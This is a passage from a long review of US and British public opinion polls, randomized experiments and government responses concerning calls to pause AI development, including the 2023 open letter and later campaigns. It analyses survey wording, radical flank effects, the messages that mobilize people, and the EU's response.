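| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% support |

Support for a pause therefore persists even when the question is substantially reworded. That could mean people have firm views on the subject, or that they will agree to almost anything that sounds cautious. The AIMS survey contains some evidence for the second explanation. Only 49% of its respondents in mid-2023 thought AI development was too fast, yet 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow it down. At least 22% of respondents, then, supported slowing AI development without saying it was too fast.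 This may reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Rethink Priorities similarly worried that questions about such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions".

The questions also left out the possible downsides of a pause. Voters who support a six-month pause may feel differently if it could delay medical research by six months or let a Chinese company take the lead. One poll did mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, Fox News, December 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, but a careful approach can mean much less than a pause.

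### Choosing between a ban and safety standards

Forced choices get around some of these problems, because agreeing with one option means giving up the other. The best recent example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. It weighted the results to match the electorate and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points. The main results were:

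- mandatory safety standards over no regulation, 78% to 8%
- mandatory safety standards over a ban, 66% to 21%
- a ban over no regulation, 63% to 17%

The remaining voters were unsure. So the same proposal won easily or lost badly depending on the alternative voters were offered. The temporary ban in these questions would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is much closer to the 2023 letter's demand than to Senator Sanders's permanent ban.

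The institute's wording favored mandatory standards. Under the standards, companies would have to install guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A voter afraid of those dangers could choose this option and expect both protection and better AI. Many supporters of a pause would object that nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for much stronger systems, but the question described the standards as if they would work. The no-regulation option made users responsible for all illegal activity and placed no requirements on companies, so its 8% share may understate support for lighter rules.

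In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is close to a conditional ban, and nearly four times as many people agreed with it as chose the ban over standards, but agreeing did not require them to give up anything.

The institute found a similar pattern for local data centers. Given a choice between no data center and one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose no data center and 21% chose to allow it. When the data center came with guardrails, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data center. The institute concluded that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. The 19-point drop fits that conclusion, but the guardrails combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, so some people may have changed their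 answer because of the retraining. The 38% who still wanted a ban may have had objections that no rule about AI could meet, such as noise or electricity prices.

The most popular idea in the survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted. This lends some support to Barnett and Scher's claim that the means to halt AI should be uncontroversial, though the question left out how the switch would work and who could press it. In 2023 the institute and YouGov had asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". According to AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled such polls, 49% were in favor and 25% against. Legal enforcement may put some people off, but the difference from other polls that year is no larger than the differences between samples.

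### Is AI moving too fast?

In 2026, pollsters without a position on AI policy have mostly asked about the speed of AI development, and their results are fairly similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. YouGov (2026) found that 71% answered "too fast" in early May.

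The latest large poll followed the wave of calls that summer and September. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel recruited by random sampling. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is the main argument made in Washington against a pause.

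People who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days before the AP-NORC poll began, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. That view is closer to Amodei's speed limits than to the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, though few respondents probably had a particular policy in mind.

Polls conflict on which age group is most worried about AI. AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those over 60. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite on a question about AI's risks: 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The polls used different questions and recruitment methods. This evidence gives campaigners little basis for expecting more support from either age group.

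*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 AIMS data to examine what correlates with support for slowing or banning AI. Support was higher among people who saw more risk in AI and among those who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. If trust in government is part of why people support restrictions, distrust may be an obstacle for campaigners, since AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI.

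### Did the calls change anyone's mind?

A poll taken after a call to pause AI cannot show that the call had an effect, though repeated polls with the same question can at least show whether opinion shifted around the time of the call.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned went as follows:

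| November 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

All of the lasting increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter came out in that period, but so did GPT-4 and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these events. The figure has been flat since then, including after the Future of Life Institute's call for a superintelligence ban in October 2025 and Anthropic's call for an option to pause, which came 18 days before the 2026 poll began. However, the question gives people who were already more concerned than excited no way to report becoming more concerned.

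Public support for banning some kinds of AI also predates the letter. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Anthis and colleagues found that 58% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In April and May 2023, just after the letter, 62% did, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many questions at once. Even forecasters who followed the subject underestimated this support, predicting only 24% when the researchers asked them in 2021.

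The most detailed record is *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), a daily survey that Jones, a sociologist, pays for himself. Since 18 April 2024, he has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", scoring their answers from −3 to +3. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30 days to 31 May 2026, by which time 8,551 people had answered. Respondents still leaned towards supporting AI development, which is in slight tension with the large majorities for a pause, although people can favor both.

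Jones looked for a turning point by fitting two straight lines to the data. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and fell by about 0.98 points a year afterwards. The date has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn probably came between mid-March and late May. No well-known call for a pause was made in that period. Barnett and Scher published their proposal in May 2025, but they wrote it for policy specialists, and few survey respondents are likely to have heard of it.

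The explanations people gave Jones suggest other causes. The odds that an answer mentioned water or electricity multiplied by more than six each year. Support also fell faster among younger people. These are signs of concern about data centers and perhaps jobs, which people could have developed without hearing about a pause.

Jones's survey could easily have missed a small effect, such as a shift of a tenth of a point, because it reaches about 330 people a month and their answers vary widely. Given that variation, the average would have to change by about a quarter of a point from the month before a call to the month after to stand out from chance. That is nearly half the decline over the whole two years.

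Other repeated surveys also show that attitudes toward AI have recently worsened. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before worsening in 2026, especially among young adults. Both surveys are too infrequent to tie the change to an event, and the rise Quinnipiac measured came before the calls for a pause in summer 2026.

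Those calls have had no obvious effect on overall opinion either. AP-NORC's 64% in late September, twelve days after Amodei's first essay, is almost the same as Pew's 63% in February. But Democrats' and Republicans' views may have diverged. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. President Trump had by then come out against a slowdown, and some of his supporters may have followed him. If so, the calls could have reduced Republican support for a slowdown by provoking him to take a side. Two polls by different organizations are weak evidence for this, and in Jones's data Republicans had been warming to AI relative to Democrats since December 2024, well before Trump had a prominent call for a slowdown to oppose.

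Polls can't settle whether calls to pause AI changed public opinion, because everyone in the country is exposed to the same news. To test a message's effect properly, researchers must decide at random who sees it.

### AI as a voting issue

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without being very worried about it. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, though half supported a pause that same month. In the same survey, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

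Campaigners sometimes cite questions about candidates instead. A memo by Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question gave voters this reason but didn't mention the candidate's party or other positions. The November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, were a better test of voters' preferences.

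*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on post-election polling by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan. When he asked voters what had driven their vote, AI came last at 1%. But when he asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

His result and the exit polls can both be true, although they appear at first to conflict. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, although not their most important issue. A voter may count data centers as a major factor alongside prices and health care, but name prices when asked what drove her vote. The 1% is the better guide to how many people would change their vote over AI alone, while the higher figure is better for judging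 how many would notice what a candidate said about it.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Most people who opposed data centers voted Democratic, according to CBS News. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and most of them still voted Republican. To show that the issue won seats, analysts would need to find voters who switched parties or turned out because of it, since most opponents of data centers might have voted Democratic anyway.

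Local ballots provide firmer evidence because voters were deciding what would actually happen. Mills reports that the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centers, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. These results look more one-sided than the AI Policy Institute's poll, partly because a ballot measure seldom offers a data center with strict AI rules as the alternative. Opposition may also have already been strong in the places that held votes.

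Krueger argued after the election that voters wanted a pause on AI itself. This gets some support from Persily's view that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, though Persily also took their complaints about electricity bills, water and the environment seriously. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard people complain that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. That mood could help a campaign for a pause, but it could equally help one for lower electricity prices or stronger unions.

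Politicians may respond to public opinion on AI even if the issue decides few votes. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen their private polling. Abbott still lost his election, while Shapiro won his.

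## Experiments on how people respond to radical demands and AI warnings

Some researchers have run randomized experiments on whether radical activists help or harm moderate ones, and others have tested which warnings about AI make people want to act.

### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Some campaigners hope that a demand for a pause will make audits or licensing look modest. The best experiments on this radical flank effect concern other movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total.

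Each participant read about two activist groups. In the climate experiment, the researchers called one of them Climate Action Today and varied its description at random. Its agenda was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of Global Warming Warning, a moderate group that lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Any difference in this group's ratings, beyond chance, therefore came from what people had read about Climate Action Today. The animal rights experiment worked the same way.

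The average support for the moderate group was as follows. The two experiments used different scales.

| What people had read about the other group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). That would move a typical participant from the middle of the ranking by support to about the 56th percentile. People also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical after reading about stone-throwing, which suggests that they were judging the group by contrast with it.

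A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The researchers suspect that outsiders pay more attention to tactics than to agendas because tactics are actions that have happened, whereas groups word their agendas to look good.

This is discouraging for pause campaigns, which mostly combine a far-reaching demand with mild tactics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI responded to one attack by condemning "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The most relevant comparison is therefore between the top two rows of the table, where tactics are moderate and only the agenda changes. Support for the moderate group was higher with the radical agenda, by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.8 in the other. Campaigners hope for this effect, but with a few hundred people in each row, both differences could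 easily be due to chance.

The radical agenda also reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for a group was 4.46 when it wanted to improve farm conditions and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human consumption of animals. Radical tactics reduced its support by only half as much, and they helped the moderates more than the radical agenda did.

A pause may not be radical in the same way, however. Most Americans tell pollsters they support one, while few would give up meat or driving within a year. If voters already regard a pause as reasonable, it can't make audits look reasonable by comparison. It could still have that effect on senators, many of whom regard a pause as extreme.

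Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design may favor contrast effects, since participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, participants' dislike of the radicals might have spread to the moderates. *Do Words Matter* (2026), a paper on how people react to media descriptions of protest, notes that a newspaper reader may read one report about one protest and never hear of a moderate alternative. Opponents can also tell the public that the two groups are the same, which Simpson and colleagues expected to weaken the effect and perhaps reverse it.

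### Backlash against disruptive protest

Radical tactics usually make people like the activists less, but they don't always harm the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people identified less with extreme climate protesters than with moderate ones and supported them less. But in the experiment with more detailed questions, the extreme protests left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

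An experiment on animal rights protests had a less favorable result. *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, reports that disruptive protests appeared to harm people's attitudes toward animals and their support for changing how society treats them. The lab's other research suggested that this backlash soon fades. The benefits found in similar experiments may fade too, since researchers usually measure both effects right after people finish reading.

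*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that used real news articles instead of invented protests. Researchers collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years. They drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed each to 26 people. The environment was more salient to the 2,573 readers than to 649 people who had read nothing. Because the articles were real, the result does not depend on the researchers' idea of a typical protest. But the comparison group read no news, so the trial cannot rule out that other environmental news, such as an article about a flood, would have had the same effect.

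Field evidence comes from a week in November 2022, when the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and afterwards. It concluded that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, within two weeks. It also saw some signs of polarization. The study had no comparison group, because the whole country had heard about the blockade, so other news that fortnight could have contributed to these changes.

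The lab thought the effect might work best in a large movement like the climate movement, where people can easily tell radical groups from moderate ones. AI safety groups are much less well known, so someone who sees PauseAI on the news may not know of a moderate organization to compare it with.

### Which AI harms make people want to act

Calls for a pause often come with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Two studies have compared that warning with others, and it came last in both.

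*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

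Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The study randomized which messages appeared together but did not give different people different warnings. Everyone saw several themes and reported which they found compelling, but people often misjudge what will persuade them. The scores are also relative, so a message can rank last and still be persuasive.

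Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk did poorly in the message test: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are established findings in psychology, but the test did not measure any of them. The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, since the researchers credit it with making the danger of nuclear war more salient. They reply that Hiroshima and the Second World War had already made such destruction familiar. They also suggest that people who already work on AI safety may misjudge how others respond to warnings of mortal danger, because they are unusual in being able to act on them.

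Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in March 2026, a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the researchers registered their plans in advance and measured people's willingness to act after they had read about a particular harm. The scores the essay reports, out of 100, include:

- environmental harms: 100
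- job losses: 58
- harm to relationships: 38
- human extinction: 14

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index so that the most effective harm received 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it was far less effective than environmental damage, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. The scores would not show how large the gap was in actual behavior.

By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation. That figure combines people who had read about different harms, so it can't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. It does show that many people will take a small step right after reading about AI, though signing a petition during a survey is much easier than going to a meeting or changing one's vote.

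Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to read about harms but did not control how angry they felt. People already inclined to protest may anger more easily, so campaigners who try to anger their audience might gain less than the result suggests.

Job losses were the most successful theme in the American study but did only moderately well in the British one. This may be because the studies asked different questions, as well as because the countries differ. The American study asked which message was compelling, which probably measures how much people care about a subject, and people can care about their jobs without seeing them as a political matter. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Focus groups are small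 and their members influence one another, so they are better for finding possible explanations than for testing them. The American study had no environmental theme, so it can't confirm the British finding that this theme did best.

One result from the British trial complicates the advice to avoid talking about extinction. People who read about AI in warfare became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. Perhaps reading about warfare helped people imagine how machines could kill everyone, whereas a general warning left readers to work out the steps. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a 2023 experiment with invented stories about AI, also supports describing the risks vividly.

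Andrew Ng, the computer scientist and founder of DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but worries about organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He thinks people already view data centers' environmental effects far too negatively. The trial's results can't settle his objection, because a false message may work as well as a true one. Also, if campaigners who fear extinction talk about water use because it tests well, a legislator who hears from their supporters will learn little about the danger that worries the campaigners.

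### Support for halting AI after reading about deception

The experiment closest to the subject of a pause was about AI in election campaigns. In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025) randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. The first read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for instance by impersonating candidates. The second read about campaigns using AI in their daily operations, the third read about AI in voter outreach, and the fourth read nothing.

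The researchers then asked whether people agreed that nobody should develop, train or use powerful AI for now, starting immediately. Of those who had read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. With just under 500 people in each group, the true effect is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points.

This proposal is more drastic than the one in the 2023 letter, because it would stop people from using powerful AI as well as stop companies from training it. That probably explains why agreement was much lower than in most polls about a six-month pause. The increase still shows that a short text about a present harm, deception in campaigns, can make people more willing to halt AI in general, even though the obvious remedy would have been a rule against such deception.

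A follow-up with 4,451 people varied which party was said to have used AI deceptively. Among participants who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported halting AI. Reading about deceptive use by either party increased support among Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, so this 2024 experiment may not reliably predict how each party's voters would respond now.

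Worry and policy views do not always change together. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Urgency is central to most calls for a pause, but it had little effect in this experiment. The deception text may have produced a different result because it described someone doing something wrong, while a forecast gives people nobody to blame.

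### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letter predicted that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

Reading about existential threats from AI made people more afraid of them but did not reduce concern about present harms, according to the University of Zurich. Participants remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe. The university calls this the first systematic evidence on the question.

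It is good evidence that people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, which counts against one version of the critics' claim. Legislative time is closer to fixed than concern is. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on extinction can't spend it on hiring software, even if every member is as worried about discrimination as before. A foundation with a set budget faces the same choice. The experiments did not examine committees or foundations, and a single text can't reproduce years of news coverage in which one subject crowds out another.

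The results are consistent with Social Change Lab's, because extinction warnings can make people more afraid of extinction and still be the least effective way to get them to act.

### An hour instead of a paragraph

Most of these experiments gave people a few paragraphs to read, but the audience at a Harvard book event heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that respondents' median estimate of this risk under unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

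A 20-point change is large, but this is weaker evidence than the trials above. Nobody randomly assigned people to this event or a different one, so there is no comparison group. People who attend an evening talk about AI catastrophe also differ from the general public, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. After a long talk, some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, the survey suggests that some warnings may have a larger effect than reading a paragraph does.

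### Experiments on politicians

Nearly all of this research studied ordinary voters rather than the politicians who make laws, but Wouters and Walgrave's Belgian experiment studied politicians. After watching news reports of larger or more united demonstrations, the politicians thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were more likely to act. Their earlier opinions strongly influenced their final views, but did not noticeably change how they responded to the protest.

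Politicians may respond differently from the public to warnings of extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against using such warnings to mobilize voters, but credits ControlAI, a small campaign group, with using them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The campaign was not an experiment, some of those parliamentarians may already have been sympathetic, and a public statement commits them to little. Still, unlike a survey participant, a legislator who spends half an hour with an expert has time to ask how the catastrophe would happen.

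A field experiment could measure how letters from constituents affect legislators' votes. Campaigners could choose half of a legislature's members at random, ask constituents to write only to those members, and compare how the two halves vote. Members talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to those who received no letters, and the comparison would understate it. The result would still be better evidence than stated intentions, and it would test PauseAI's claim that letters from voters make legislators act on expert advice.

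### The missing test of a pause demand

None of the experiments above tested the radical flank effect, which would require showing people a demand for an AI pause and then asking them about milder rules. Jungherr and colleagues measured support for a halt as an outcome, after people had read about something else. The American message test and the British trial varied the harm they described but did not vary the proposed remedy.

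The closest thing to a test is YouGov's second poll of 2023, which varied what people heard about the open letter. Support for a pause was three points higher among those who heard only the signatories' case than among those who heard nothing. If that difference was not due to chance, the signatories' call slightly raised support for a pause. YouGov did not report whether it changed support for anything else.

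A proper test would randomly assign people to read about a campaign for a pause, a campaign for mandatory audits, or an unrelated subject, then have them all judge the same bill requiring audits. Asking some of them a week later would show whether the effect lasted and whether it came from the quick comparison in Simpson and colleagues' design. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics, the study would need about 800 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size, which is plausible for a radical agenda with moderate tactics, would take about 3,200 per group.

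In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 for experiments with about 1,600 people in each of two countries. A direct test of a pause demand would probably cost a few times that, which is a small fraction of what PauseAI has already spent.

### From survey answers to laws and budgets

Experiments measure how a message affects the people who read it, but most people never read any particular message. In an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, a story about AI deception raised support for a halt by 9 points. If a tenth of the country read that story and the effect lasted, national support would rise by 0.9 points. That change is too small to detect in a poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. Messages can therefore persuade people in experiments even though national polls stayed flat after most calls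 for a pause.

The experiments also leave out opponents' replies. Participants who read a warning do not then hear a president say that slowing down would hand the future to China, or see their own party take a side. A message that gains 9 points in a survey could gain nothing in a public debate, or gain support in one party and lose it in the other.

Public opinion also has to matter to politicians before it changes a law. Participants in Jungherr and colleagues' research strongly disapproved of deceptive AI in campaigns, but their ratings of the party responsible barely changed. A legislator might reasonably conclude that voters who forgive their party for deceiving them with AI would also forgive it for failing to regulate AI.

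Public pressure can succeed in local disputes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London protest with a petition of over 1,800 signatures in a small Pennsylvania town, which it credits with stopping a data center. The essay presents this contrast as a real-life example of Social Change Lab's result. But signing a petition is easier than attending a protest, and a town can reject one building far more easily than a national government can halt an industry. The campaigns' different concerns, extinction in London and water in Pennsylvania, may therefore explain only part of the gap.

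Even a large experimental program could not establish how a call for a pause affected national law, because researchers can't randomly assign which national legislatures receive an open letter. Researchers have studied the effects on budgets even less. The 2023 letter asked for public funding for technical safety research, but none of the results above show whether reading such a letter makes voters or legislators more willing to pay for it.

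## The 2023 open letter and the government action that followed

No AI company paused in response to the March 2023 letter. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Anthony Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, so he would have had good reason to report a pause if there had been one.

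OpenAI appeared to come closest to pausing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He did not credit the letter. He called its framing wrong and said that tests a model must pass matter more than a calendar-based pause. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus guessed that early trials had disappointed OpenAI and that it was waiting for better ideas before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The letter had asked for a verifiable pause, but no one outside the company could check Altman's statement.

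Governments did more that year than companies, and the institute has listed much of it as progress since the letter. The main events were:

- 6 December 2022: the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adds general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act
- 13 March 2023: Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models
- 14 March: the European Parliament's lead negotiators propose rules for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI releases GPT-4
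- 22 March: the pause letter
- 17 April: twelve members of the European Parliament reply to it
- 4 May: the White House meets the heads of leading AI companies
- 16 May: Altman and Marcus testify in the Senate
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction
- June: Britain announces an AI summit
- 21 July: seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House
- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI
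- 1–2 November: the summit at Bletchley Park
- December: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act

Here, a link between the letter and one of these steps counts as well supported if the officials involved said they were responding to the letter. It counts as plausible if there is some evidence of influence beyond the timing, and unsupported if the step merely came later or was already under way.

### When attention to AI rose

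Attention to AI had jumped well before the letter. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) used Google search data to show that public attention was much higher after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Stewart published it on 23 February, a month before the letter.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles about AI in the Swedish press rose significantly from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

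The tone of coverage also changed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted the language of news articles into frames, which are patterns of words that describe a type of situation. After ChatGPT's release, the share of the frame for warnings tripled, and that of the frame for risky situations rose 1.87 times. The paper also reports more references to "AI dangers" that did not explain the danger. The period after the release ran into spring 2023 and included the letter, so some of the extra warnings were probably reports about it. A comparison of before and after ChatGPT can't separate those reports from the rest.

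Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a hostile account of the coverage, begins in February 2023, when a New York Times reporter published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's technology chief described the story as one of the newspaper's most-read ever. According to Techdirt, newspapers then competed to print the most alarming headline, and the open letter appeared while they were doing so.

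News coverage of the narrower subject of existential risk also predated the letter. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned existential risk together with AI, and their number rose clearly from about 2017. Her survey of British newspapers found that the subject had become a major talking point by the end of May 2023. By then the letter had appeared, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety had released its statement.

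The claim that the letter started the wave of attention is therefore unsupported. The letter plausibly turned some of that attention toward slowing AI, since it called for that and most earlier coverage was about other things. Comparing daily counts of articles about slowing AI before and after 22 March would be a good way to test this.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which did not call for a pause, could also explain anything the letter might have caused from June 2023 on. People often confuse the two documents. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that both have become known as "the Pause letters", and reports that 59% of Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey supported them. Rethink Priorities had found 51% support for a pause, so the 59% figure appears to come from its separate poll on the extinction statement.

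A common criticism also confuses the March letter with the May statement. *Measuring the Machine* recounts the complaint that some leading signatories ran the AI companies and could have paused by themselves. That was a fair point about the May statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, but none of the three had signed the March letter.

A politician influenced by the letter would probably talk about the pace of development or a race between laboratories, while one influenced by the May statement would be more likely to mention extinction or compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In her annual address in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to a possible risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* cites the speech as a sign of the wider shift in conversations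 about AI safety, but her reference to extinction points to the May statement more than to the letter.

The letter may have helped produce the statement. Tegmark had wanted to make experts feel safe raising the subject, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both documents. However, the company heads may have signed the statement because it did not require them to do anything.

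### The European Parliament's reply and the AI Act

The clearest government response came 26 days after the letter. On 17 April, a group of legislators published their own open letter, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023). The twelve signatories from the European Parliament (2023) included Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the co-rapporteurs steering the AI Act through Parliament. The others came from parties ranging from the Greens to the conservative right.

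The legislators noted the call for a six-month moratorium and shared some of the letter's concerns. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. This was a generous reading of the letter, since it left out the pause. The legislators promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, large models like GPT-4 that companies can adapt to many tasks. They also asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit, and urged companies and non-democratic countries to show restraint.

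Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported four days earlier that Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium. Fox News quoted Tudorache calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", although he treated it as a signal.

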